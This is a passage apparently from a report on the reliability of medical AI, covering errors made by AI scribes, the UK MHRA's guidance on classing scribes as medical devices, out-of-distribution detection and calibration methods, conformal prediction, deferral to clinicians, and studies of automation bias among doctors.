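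Removing silence and noise would not have prevented the Heber City error, because the film's dialogue was real speech. The software needed to identify which voices belonged to the incident. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, adding other people's speech made 66.9% of notes unsafe even at the lowest volume tested, far more than office or traffic noise did. Television is common in homes that police visit, so the error may not have come from an unfamiliar input. It was easy to spot, but a false sentence from a crime drama might have looked like evidence.

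### When a scribe is a medical device

On 29 July 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, its guidance on which AI scribes it regulates. Under the guidance, a scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer's labels, instructions and advertising determine that purpose.

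| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions named in the conversation | No |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
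| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not exempt a product if its advertising makes medical claims. A hallucination, even one that invents a diagnosis, does not by itself make a scribe a medical device, because the manufacturer did not intend that output. But the guidance tells manufacturers to reduce such risks through design before relying on warnings.

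The MHRA reasons that a record of a clinical conversation isn't a diagnostic tool just because it helps a doctor decide. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, said in Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* that hospitals, suppliers and clinicians had asked how to distinguish the two. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital leaders that Tallon co-signed, says the guidance follows a national commission's call for regulation proportionate to risk. It makes users responsible for checking an AI scribe's output before relying on it.

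In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a scribe does more than transcribe, since it also selects what is important enough to include in the summary. An omission can influence treatment even if the product never suggests a treatment. The college also warns that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals, and that similar products may face different rules because they are marketed differently. The MHRA's own examples confirm the last point, because they include two scribes with identical functions, only one of which is a medical device. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors aren't trained to assess how accurate these products are.

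*AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, treats the guidance as a clarification of existing law, but the practical requirements for suppliers did change. They previously had to register a scribe as a Class I medical device to join the NHS's list of suppliers, which the Ontario audit had cited as good practice. Dropping this requirement may matter less than it seems, because Class I devices, unlike those in Class IIa and above, don't need certification by an outside body.

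England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) announced an investigation into AI scribes on 6 August. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says the investigation will look at how scribes have harmed or could harm adults in acute hospitals, and who is accountable for their safety. HSSIB is concerned that systems for reporting AI-related incidents are not yet good enough to reveal emerging risks. The MHRA's reporting scheme received five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the start of May, fewer than experts expected, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of an HSJ article. HSSIB plans to publish its findings in summer 2027.

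## Detecting an unfamiliar input

Incident reports depend on someone noticing an error. Software can also check each input as it arrives and flag those that look unlike the training data. The simplest method is to flag inputs on which the model has low confidence, but this can miss unfamiliar ones, because a classifier can be very confident about an image that resembles nothing it was trained on.

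### Why high confidence can be wrong

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each diagnosis on its list. A function called softmax turns these logits, z, into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1, so each one only measures how likely a diagnosis is relative to the others on the list. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. If a picture of an airplane contains a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, the classifier may assign "cat" a probability close to 1.

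Confidence can even rise as an input gets stranger, because the logits of many networks grow roughly in proportion to the input when it is very large. If the logits for two possible diagnoses are 2 and 1, the first diagnosis gets a probability of 73%. If an error in the data makes the logits ten times larger, 20 and 10, that probability rises to 99.995%.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, found this effect in intensive-care records. They multiplied one value in a record by 10, 100 or 1,000, then tried to detect the altered records by a simple network's low confidence. The AUROC was 0.41, 0.27 and 0.14. An AUROC below 0.5 means the network was usually more confident about the altered records than about the real ones.

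### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure the mismatch, developers sort cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σ_s (n_s / N) · |accuracy_s − confidence_s|

Here n_s is the number of cases in bin s and N is the total. Suppose a model averages 95% confidence on 600 scans and gets 90% of them right, and averages 70% confidence on another 400 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives every patient the overall disease rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell sick patients from healthy ones.

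In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google (2019) measured how calibration changes under distribution shift. They distorted ImageNet photographs in 80 ways, applying 16 effects, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table shows the ECE at three points in the range of results.

| Method | Best quarter of distortions (limit) | Median | Worst quarter (limit) |
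|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant, which developers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data. It worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew considerably as the distortions got stronger. The gap stayed smaller with an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks.

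Even ensembles did poorly on wholly new categories. Ovadia and colleagues trained models to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test data. Of the predictions the best method made with at least 90% confidence, less than 65% were right.

The calibration of hospital models also gets worse over time. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities became less accurate as the rate of kidney injury and its relation to the predictors changed.

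### Four common detectors

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

*Highest class probability.* This method flags an input when the model's top probability is too low:

flag x if max_k p_k < t

It needs no extra training, and Li and colleagues say it is still competitive with more complicated methods. But it mistakes doubt between two known diagnoses for unfamiliarity, so it can flag a routine scan on the border between two grades of a disease and accept the airplane.

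*Distance from the training data.* The second method uses the network's features, e(x), which are the values in the layer just before the logits. Developers first average the features of the training images for each diagnosis c, which gives μ_c. They then calculate how the features usually vary around those averages, which gives the covariance matrix Σ. The score for a new image is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest average:

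d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the usual spread. If there is only one feature and its standard deviation is 2, an image 6 units from the nearest average scores (6/2)² = 9.

This method depends on features that the network learned for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance to detect dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

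*Energy score.* In its basic form, this score adds up the evidence for all the known answers:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The detector flags inputs with high energy, which indicates little evidence for any class. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but energy also depends on their overall level. For example, logits of 10 and 5 give a top probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 2 and −3. Their energies are about −10 and −2, so a threshold of −5 flags only the second input. The method fails when an unfamiliar input produces large logits, as the altered hospital records could.

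*Disagreement within an ensemble.* Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar inputs, but on other inputs they may differ. One measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely:

disagreement = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of the networks' H(p)

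Suppose four networks choose between two diagnoses. If every network gives each diagnosis a 50% probability, the disagreement is 0, which suggests an ambiguous image. If two networks are 99% sure of one diagnosis and two are 99% sure of the other, the average probability for each diagnosis is also 50%, but the disagreement is 0.64.

Ovadia and colleagues tested the ensembles' averaged probabilities and found that five networks gave most of the benefit. Using five networks still takes about five times as much computing as using one. Networks trained on the same data may also learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

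### Near and far OOD inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they are obviously different. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of medical tests based on this distinction. One test uses a classifier that separates patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on T1-weighted scans, a type of brain MRI.

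| Kind of input | Examples |
|---|---|
| Same diagnoses, different image | A scan from a make of scanner left out of training; a T2-weighted scan |
| Near OOD | A brain with stroke damage or a large tumour; a CT scan of the same patients |
| Far OOD | An MRI scan of the heart or the abdomen |

The near inputs matter most in medicine because they are the ones a working system will probably encounter. If a heart scan ends up in a queue of brain scans, staff or a check of the order form will usually catch the mistake. A brain scan with a tumour belongs in the queue, but a classifier whose only labels are healthy and Alzheimer's disease has to assign it one of them, and either will look plausible. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) therefore defines near OOD inputs as diseases missing from the training data, and calls detecting them the clinically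 relevant task.

Not all researchers separate near from far unfamiliar inputs in the same way. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the standard ImageNet test sorts images into near and far by how hard they are to detect. Detectors therefore do worse on that test's near images partly by definition.

### Tests on medical data

In a July 2026 University of Amsterdam thesis, Azizmalayeri concludes that current detectors catch obvious OOD patients but struggle with subtler shifts. Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed how large this difference is by comparing 24 detectors on networks trained on intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die in hospital.

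The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on MIMIC-IV, a database with 18,180 usable patients. For the far test, the OOD patients came from eICU, a multi-hospital database. For the near tests, the team trained only on patients from one heart unit or only on patients older than 70, and treated the rest of MIMIC-IV as OOD. The last three detectors all used the same type of network. The autoencoder, a separate model, compresses and rebuilds each record and flags those it rebuilds badly.

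| Detector | Other database (far) | Other care units (near) | Aged 70 or under (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.568 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.554 |
| Energy score | 0.385 | 0.665 | 0.542 |
| Highest class probability | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.539 |

The best detectors were almost perfect at identifying patients from the other database, while confidence, measured as the highest class probability, did much worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.195. Using a transformer, a newer type of network, raised this to 0.661. The near-perfect scores may partly reflect differences in record-keeping between hospitals, since the inputs included how many times staff had taken each measurement.

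A patient of 69 can have much the same record as a patient of 71, so perhaps no detector could separate the two age groups, and a model may predict equally well for both. This makes the poor results for age less alarming. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also note this overlap. It doesn't explain the results for records in which they multiplied one value by ten, as a misplaced decimal point would. The best detector's AUROC for those records was only 0.78 in MIMIC-IV and 0.84 in eICU.

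Azizmalayeri warns that if these patients are missed, unreliable predictions could distort comparisons of quality between intensive-care units and lead to poor choices about preventing falls. To remedy overconfidence, the thesis also proposes treating unusually large values inside a network as a warning sign, a method that first appeared in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024).

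Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 datasets of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. They found that the detector with the best results on everyday photographs is probably a poor choice for medical images. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) deals with this by retuning the detectors for each benchmark.

This tuning makes the comparison between detectors fairer, but it uses sample OOD images that the benchmark supplies. A hospital has no sample images of a disease nobody expected, so a detector may do worse there than its published score suggests.

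Results also vary between kinds of far OOD input. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), the best AUROC was above 0.99 for slides with a different type of stain. For slides from other cancers, it was 0.989 for one set of brain tumours and 0.937 for uterine tumours. A modest difference in AUROC can mean a large difference in errors. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group (familiar or OOD) correctly, the detector misclassified 5% of the other group for the brain tumours and 38% for the uterine tumours.

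### How many flags are right

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are rare, as in screening for a rare disease. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans, of which 50 are OOD. A detector that catches 90% of OOD scans flags 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,950 scans, that adds about 498 false alarms. Of the roughly 543 flagged scans, only 45, or about one in twelve, are OOD.

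This detector would count as excellent in most benchmarks. If the scores of familiar and OOD scans follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.98. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.57, like the autoencoder in the age test, would have to flag about 8,500 of the 10,000 scans to catch 45 of the 50 OOD scans.

A lower false-alarm rate helps a great deal. If the first detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of familiar scans, the hospital would get about 95 flags, and nearly half would be correct. Whether 543 flags are too many depends on what the hospital does with each one. If a radiologist spends one minute on each, reviewing them all takes about nine hours.

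### Failures that no input detector can catch

Some failures would escape even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The argument takes three steps:

1. An input detector's score depends only on the input, x.
2. Under concept shift, the correct answer for x can change while the inputs stay exactly as common as before.
3. The detector then produces the same flags before and after the change, although the model now makes more mistakes.

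The change in the referral rule for diabetic eye disease, described earlier, is such a case. Lowering the detector's threshold wouldn't reveal the new errors, because the detector would flag more photographs both before and after the change.

Developers could give the detector more information, such as the version of the guideline in force for each record. A new version would then be an unfamiliar input, and the detector could flag it. This works for changes that someone has thought to record, but not if doctors gradually start to apply a diagnosis differently and nobody writes that down.

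*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, even with many cases, nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new data without either correct answers for those data or assumptions about the type of shift, so no single estimation method works for every type. Comparing many new cases with earlier ones can still reveal that the inputs have shifted. But in a pure concept shift, the correct answers change while the mix of inputs stays the same, so someone has to check recent answers to find it.

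The argument shows that an input detector isn't enough, but one may still be useful. A new scanner or a new disease often changes the image, and in these cases the dispute is about whether a detector can learn to detect the change.

### Can a detector learn what it has never seen?

The usual detectors measure either confidence, which shows whether a model is unsure which known answer to give, or distance, which shows whether its features for the input are unusual. Li and colleagues argue that these detectors are flawed in principle because neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

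Researchers tested the limit of feature-based detectors by training a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD photographs, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even then, it could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from the familiar photographs. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, but that may be too strong, because a more flexible classifier might have found a difference that the linear one missed.

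In the same paper, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than ten points on average. But the best features for detecting one set of OOD images worsened detection of other sets, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect can't tell which features to keep.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the problem mathematically. In use, a system receives a mixture of familiar and OOD inputs:

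p_use(x) = (1 − π) · p_familiar(x) + π · p_OOD(x)

where π is the share of OOD inputs. The algorithm trains on familiar data only. Detection is learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's average error approaches the lowest possible error for every pair of familiar and OOD distributions under consideration. The paper proves that there are settings in which no algorithm can do this.

When familiar and OOD inputs overlap, the training data alone can't determine which detector is best. Suppose two hospitals have identical training data, in which 10% of the X-rays are faint. At the first hospital, every OOD scan shows another part of the body, so the best detector accepts faint X-rays. At the second, a new disease always produces faint X-rays and soon accounts for most faint X-rays there, so the best detector flags them. Any algorithm trained on this data learns the same detector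 for both hospitals, so it must do badly at one of them.

An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows that learning to detect OOD inputs can also be impossible when they never overlap with familiar ones. But it finds that detection is learnable for far OOD images, which differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

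Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such results make detection look more hopeless than it is in practice. They agree that a lack of overlap is not enough, and prove this in a stronger form. But suppose that every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. A simple rule then works:

accept x if it lies within τ of a training example; otherwise flag it

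This rule never accepts an OOD input, because none lies that close to a training example. With few training examples, it also flags many familiar inputs, but the share of familiar inputs it flags falls towards zero as more examples fill the gaps. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, developers can calculate in advance how many examples will be enough.

That number can be enormous. Putting one example in every cell of a grid with ten divisions per feature takes 100 examples for two features and 10 billion for ten. Real images fill only a small part of the possible space, so the task is easier than this calculation suggests.

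Assuming a gap is a bigger problem in medicine. A brain scan with a small, unfamiliar lesion may be closer to a healthy scan of the same person than two healthy people's scans are to each other. No useful τ exists in that case. The guarantee therefore mainly covers far OOD inputs, which detectors usually catch in medical tests anyway.

### When the output is text

Detection works much the same way when a classifier sorts text instead of photographs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to sort online posts into ten topics and then gave them other kinds of text. Ensembles were best at detecting the unfamiliar text, as they were with photographs.

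A model's highest probability is a poorer measure of its confidence when the model writes its answer, because it spreads its probability over many sentences, several of which may mean the same thing. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 each to "pneumonia is likely", "this is probably pneumonia" and "the likely cause is pneumonia". The highest probability of any sentence is 0.3, which suggests doubt, although the model gives pneumonia a probability of at least 0.9.

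Averaging the probabilities of all the words in a report can hide serious doubt about one of them. Suppose 29 tokens in a 30-token report have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.1. The geometric mean is still 0.92. If the doubtful token is the "no" in "no fracture", the report could say the opposite of what the scan shows. To catch this, software would have to identify the words that matter most and check them individually.

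An alternative to an ensemble is to generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree in meaning. This takes more computing time. Like Koenecke and colleagues' comparison of two Whisper transcripts, it also misses any mistake the model makes every time.

Distance-based detectors are hard to use with a commercial LLM because outsiders have neither its training data nor its internal features. A clinic could instead compare each new message with messages it has already received. That would show whether the message is unusual for the clinic, but a question that is common there may be rare in the LLM's training data, and vice versa.

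More specialised checks, such as the voice activity detectors and translation quality estimators described earlier, can catch failures that their developers expected, even on familiar inputs. They do not test whether an input is familiar, so none is a general test for OOD inputs.

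## Declining to answer and handing over to a person

A low confidence score or a detector's flag is useful only if the system then treats the case differently. It can withhold its answer, list several possible answers, or pass the case to a person. All three have drawbacks. In the Thai eye clinics described earlier, a patient whose photograph was rejected could face a long journey.

### Answering only some cases

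In selective prediction, a system gives its answer f(x) only when a confidence score s(x) reaches a threshold τ. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) judges such a system by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its risk, which is the average loss on those cases. If every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0, the risk is the error rate among answered cases:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

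error rate among answered cases = wrong answers given / cases answered

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow (1970) with the best rule for setting the confidence threshold above which a system should answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a referral. If the system has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should answer when p is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for a referral is a tenth of that for an error, the threshold is 90%. The rule assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated.

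Suppose a model makes 80 errors in 1,000 familiar cases, and its developers set it to decline the 200 cases it is least confident about. Then a new scanner arrives, and the model makes 160 errors in the next 1,000 cases.

| | Familiar cases | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model answers everything | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Errors among the cases it declines | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
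| Errors among the cases it answers | 30 of 800 (3.75%) | 140 of 800 (17.5%) |

On familiar cases, declining cuts the error rate by more than half. After the shift, the remaining answers have a slightly higher error rate than if the model had answered every case. Declining 200 cases at random would remove about 32 errors, but this rule removes only 20 because the model is now more confident in many of its wrong answers than in its right ones.

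These numbers are invented, but experiments also show that models get worse at choosing when to decline as inputs become less like their training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compared selective classifiers, which can decline to answer, with a perfect rule that declines the wrong answers first. The classifiers fell further behind the perfect rule as the inputs became less familiar, in tests that included distorted photographs and cancer images from a new hospital.

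### Listing several possible answers

A system can also list every diagnosis that it can't yet rule out. Conformal prediction sets the length of this list so that it contains the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works like this:

1. Developers collect n cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each case, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
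3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the share of misses they will tolerate. Call this score q.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 900th score. If q is 0.85, the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A patient whose probabilities are 70% for a harmless mole, 20% for melanoma and 10% for a wart gets the list "mole or melanoma". The system could then refer every patient whose list has more than one entry.

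The method guarantees that:

P(the list contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new case resembles the calibration cases, or more exactly that all the cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 900. This is true even for a poor model, although its lists will be longer. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that a guarantee is of limited use if the range of answers becomes too wide to guide a decision.

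The 90% guarantee is also an average over all patients. If 2% of them have a disease, lists that never mention it could still be right for the other 98%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to patients whose list contains only one diagnosis. If 500 of 1,000 patients get such a list, and all 100 of the permitted misses fall among them, 20% of these single diagnoses are wrong. An extension called conformal risk control lets developers limit a different average loss, such as one that counts a missed cancer more heavily than a missed wart, but it also requires exchangeable cases.

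A new scanner breaks this assumption. For covariate shift, a weighted version can restore the guarantee by counting each calibration case in proportion to how much more common that kind of input has become:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_calibration(x)

Suppose portable X-rays made up 10% of the calibration cases but make up 40% of new ones. Developers give each portable X-ray in the calibration set a weight of 4 and every other case a weight of 2/3. They then choose q from the weighted scores, including the new patient's weight in the total.

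The guarantee requires the exact ratio of the two densities. That ratio is easy to find for one recorded feature, such as whether the machine was portable or fixed, but nobody knows it for whole images, so developers must estimate it. Weighting also can't help if the calibration set contains nothing like the new input. Nor does it account for changes in the correct diagnosis for a given image, because the weights only adjust for changes in how common each kind of image is.

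### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold ignores whether a clinician would do any better on the cases that the system declines. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, described a system from Google that takes this into account. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2023. The system, CoDoC, learns from past cases and needs only the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for each. In simplified form, it estimates for every score z:

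advantage(z) = how often clinicians are right − how often the AI is right

CoDoC defers to a clinician when it estimates an advantage in doing so, usually in a band of middling scores. Confirmed cancers are rare, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to keep a few unusual cases from determining where that band begins and ends.

On past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, CoDoC, which decides when to defer to the usual two readers, would have found as many cancers as those readers did alone. It would have reduced recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The same diagnostic AI was less accurate on women from an American screening centre, but CoDoC still did better there than either the AI or the radiologists alone, with 55% fewer human readings.

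That second result shows that deferral can work on an unfamiliar population, but CoDoC had first learned from 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers. A hospital can prepare this way before installing a product. The method would not help with a scanner upgrade that nobody had noticed.

Deferral also gave some products little or no benefit. CoDoC improved three of five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. For the two strongest, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a more flexible rule to the test answers themselves, and it still barely improved on the AI alone. Those two systems were much better than the radiologists, and their scores gave little indication of when a radiologist would be right and the AI wrong. All the CoDoC results come from historical data (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

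A newer Dutch study tested a simpler rule, in which AI decides alone when it is certain and radiologists read the rest. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that the rule kept recalls and cancer detection close to normal in a test on more than 41,000 past mammograms. According to MedImaging's *AI hybrid strategy improves mammogram interpretation*, the AI's AUROC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it wasn't. AI alone would have made 19% of the decisions to recall a woman. Verboom, one of the researchers, says in a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, that it may be more acceptable for radiologists to review those cases too.

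Deferral has also been used in live screening. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues of 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. In one arm, no radiologist read the mammograms that AI classified as low risk, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. This approach found more cancers, but the AI support may explain the increase, so the result doesn't show that it was safe to leave the low-risk mammograms unread.

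### The argument from human review

Many products give a person every answer to check, not just the doubtful ones. Their makers can argue that errors are tolerable because a professional will correct them before they do harm. To correct an error, the reviewer must see the source, have time to check it, know the right answer and not simply accept the machine's. If each condition held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, the reviewer would catch only about 66% of them.

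Clinicians who sign AI-drafted notes often lack a source to check them against, or the time to do so. They took part in the consultation, but may have to rely on memory if they sign the note hours later. If the vendor has deleted the recording, as Nabla did, they have nothing else to check the note against. Even with a recording, replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes, which could cancel out the time the scribe saved.

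Editing a draft does not always save much time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomised trial at a hospital in Kyoto, in which 17 doctors wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited an LLM's draft finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who started from nothing, but the difference could be due to chance. The doctors who edited drafts took longer to write referrals.

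A person reviewing a translation often doesn't know the right answer. Even with plenty of time, a nurse who reads only English can't tell whether the Dinka version of the instructions says "fever" or "frog". Translating the text back into English may not expose the error, because software that consistently confuses the two words may turn "frog" back into "fever". This is why the American health rules described earlier require a qualified human translator to review critical texts.

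Radiologists can see the mammogram itself and usually know how to interpret it, so they are a good test of whether people defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

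| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This tendency to favour a machine's suggestion is called automation bias. The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions may have raised the scores in the middle column above what the radiologists would have scored unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

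A study from the University of Nottingham avoided both problems by using a commercial AI product and comparing ten readers with their own unaided results. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On mammograms where the AI wrongly marked healthy tissue, specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the readers seem to have dismissed many of the false alarms. However, they always read unaided first and with AI six weeks later, so some of the change may have come from the order.

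Experience may protect readers better in other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable with or without AI.

Even a person who knows the right answer may follow the AI's wrong one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainees wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees had classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate.

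### Doctors working with language models

Doctors also follow wrong advice from LLMs, even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Researchers randomly gave half of them GPT-4o's normal recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors given the errors scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

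If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points, larger than the average across all cases. The doctors were also free to ignore the recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* notes that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT.

There is little evidence that doctors do much better overall with an LLM, an improvement that might make its wrong advice acceptable. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without an LLM, and could combine results from no more than three for any one outcome.

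| Outcome | Studies | Effect of adding an LLM | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as likely | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Score for diagnosis and treatment decisions | 2 | 4.88 points higher | 0.65 to 9.12 points higher |
| Time taken | 3 | 0.4 minutes longer | 4.18 shorter to 4.97 longer |

Only the improvement in scores was statistically significant, and the review predicts that another study could find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. Clinical documents improved in quality, but about 26% to 36% still contained factual errors. These errors are the most direct evidence against relying on clinicians to correct drafts.

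A second meta-analysis with more data, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025), reports a small but significant benefit across 15 studies with 498 physicians. The average gain was 0.2 standard deviations, which would put a typical assisted doctor ahead of about 58% of unassisted ones. Better decisions may take longer. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on treatment decisions by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

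A later trial was less encouraging than the earlier Kenyan study, in which AI reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had an LLM and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the result favoured the LLM, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial found no sign of harm.

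Adding a human reviewer can even make results worse. Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people improved results when they were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. An AI that outperforms reviewers on familiar cases may do worse than them on unfamiliar ones, so a hospital can't decide whether to add a reviewer based on the system's record on familiar cases.

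### Designs that make review work better

Withholding the AI's guess from the reviewer prevents automation bias. When CoDoC defers a case, clinicians read it as usual, without the AI. But HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises an analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from judging the case themselves first. Hiding the output to limit the harm from a bad system may therefore lose some of this benefit when the system is good.

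Software can instead show the output with a warning about how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in a randomised trial of 72 doctors, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

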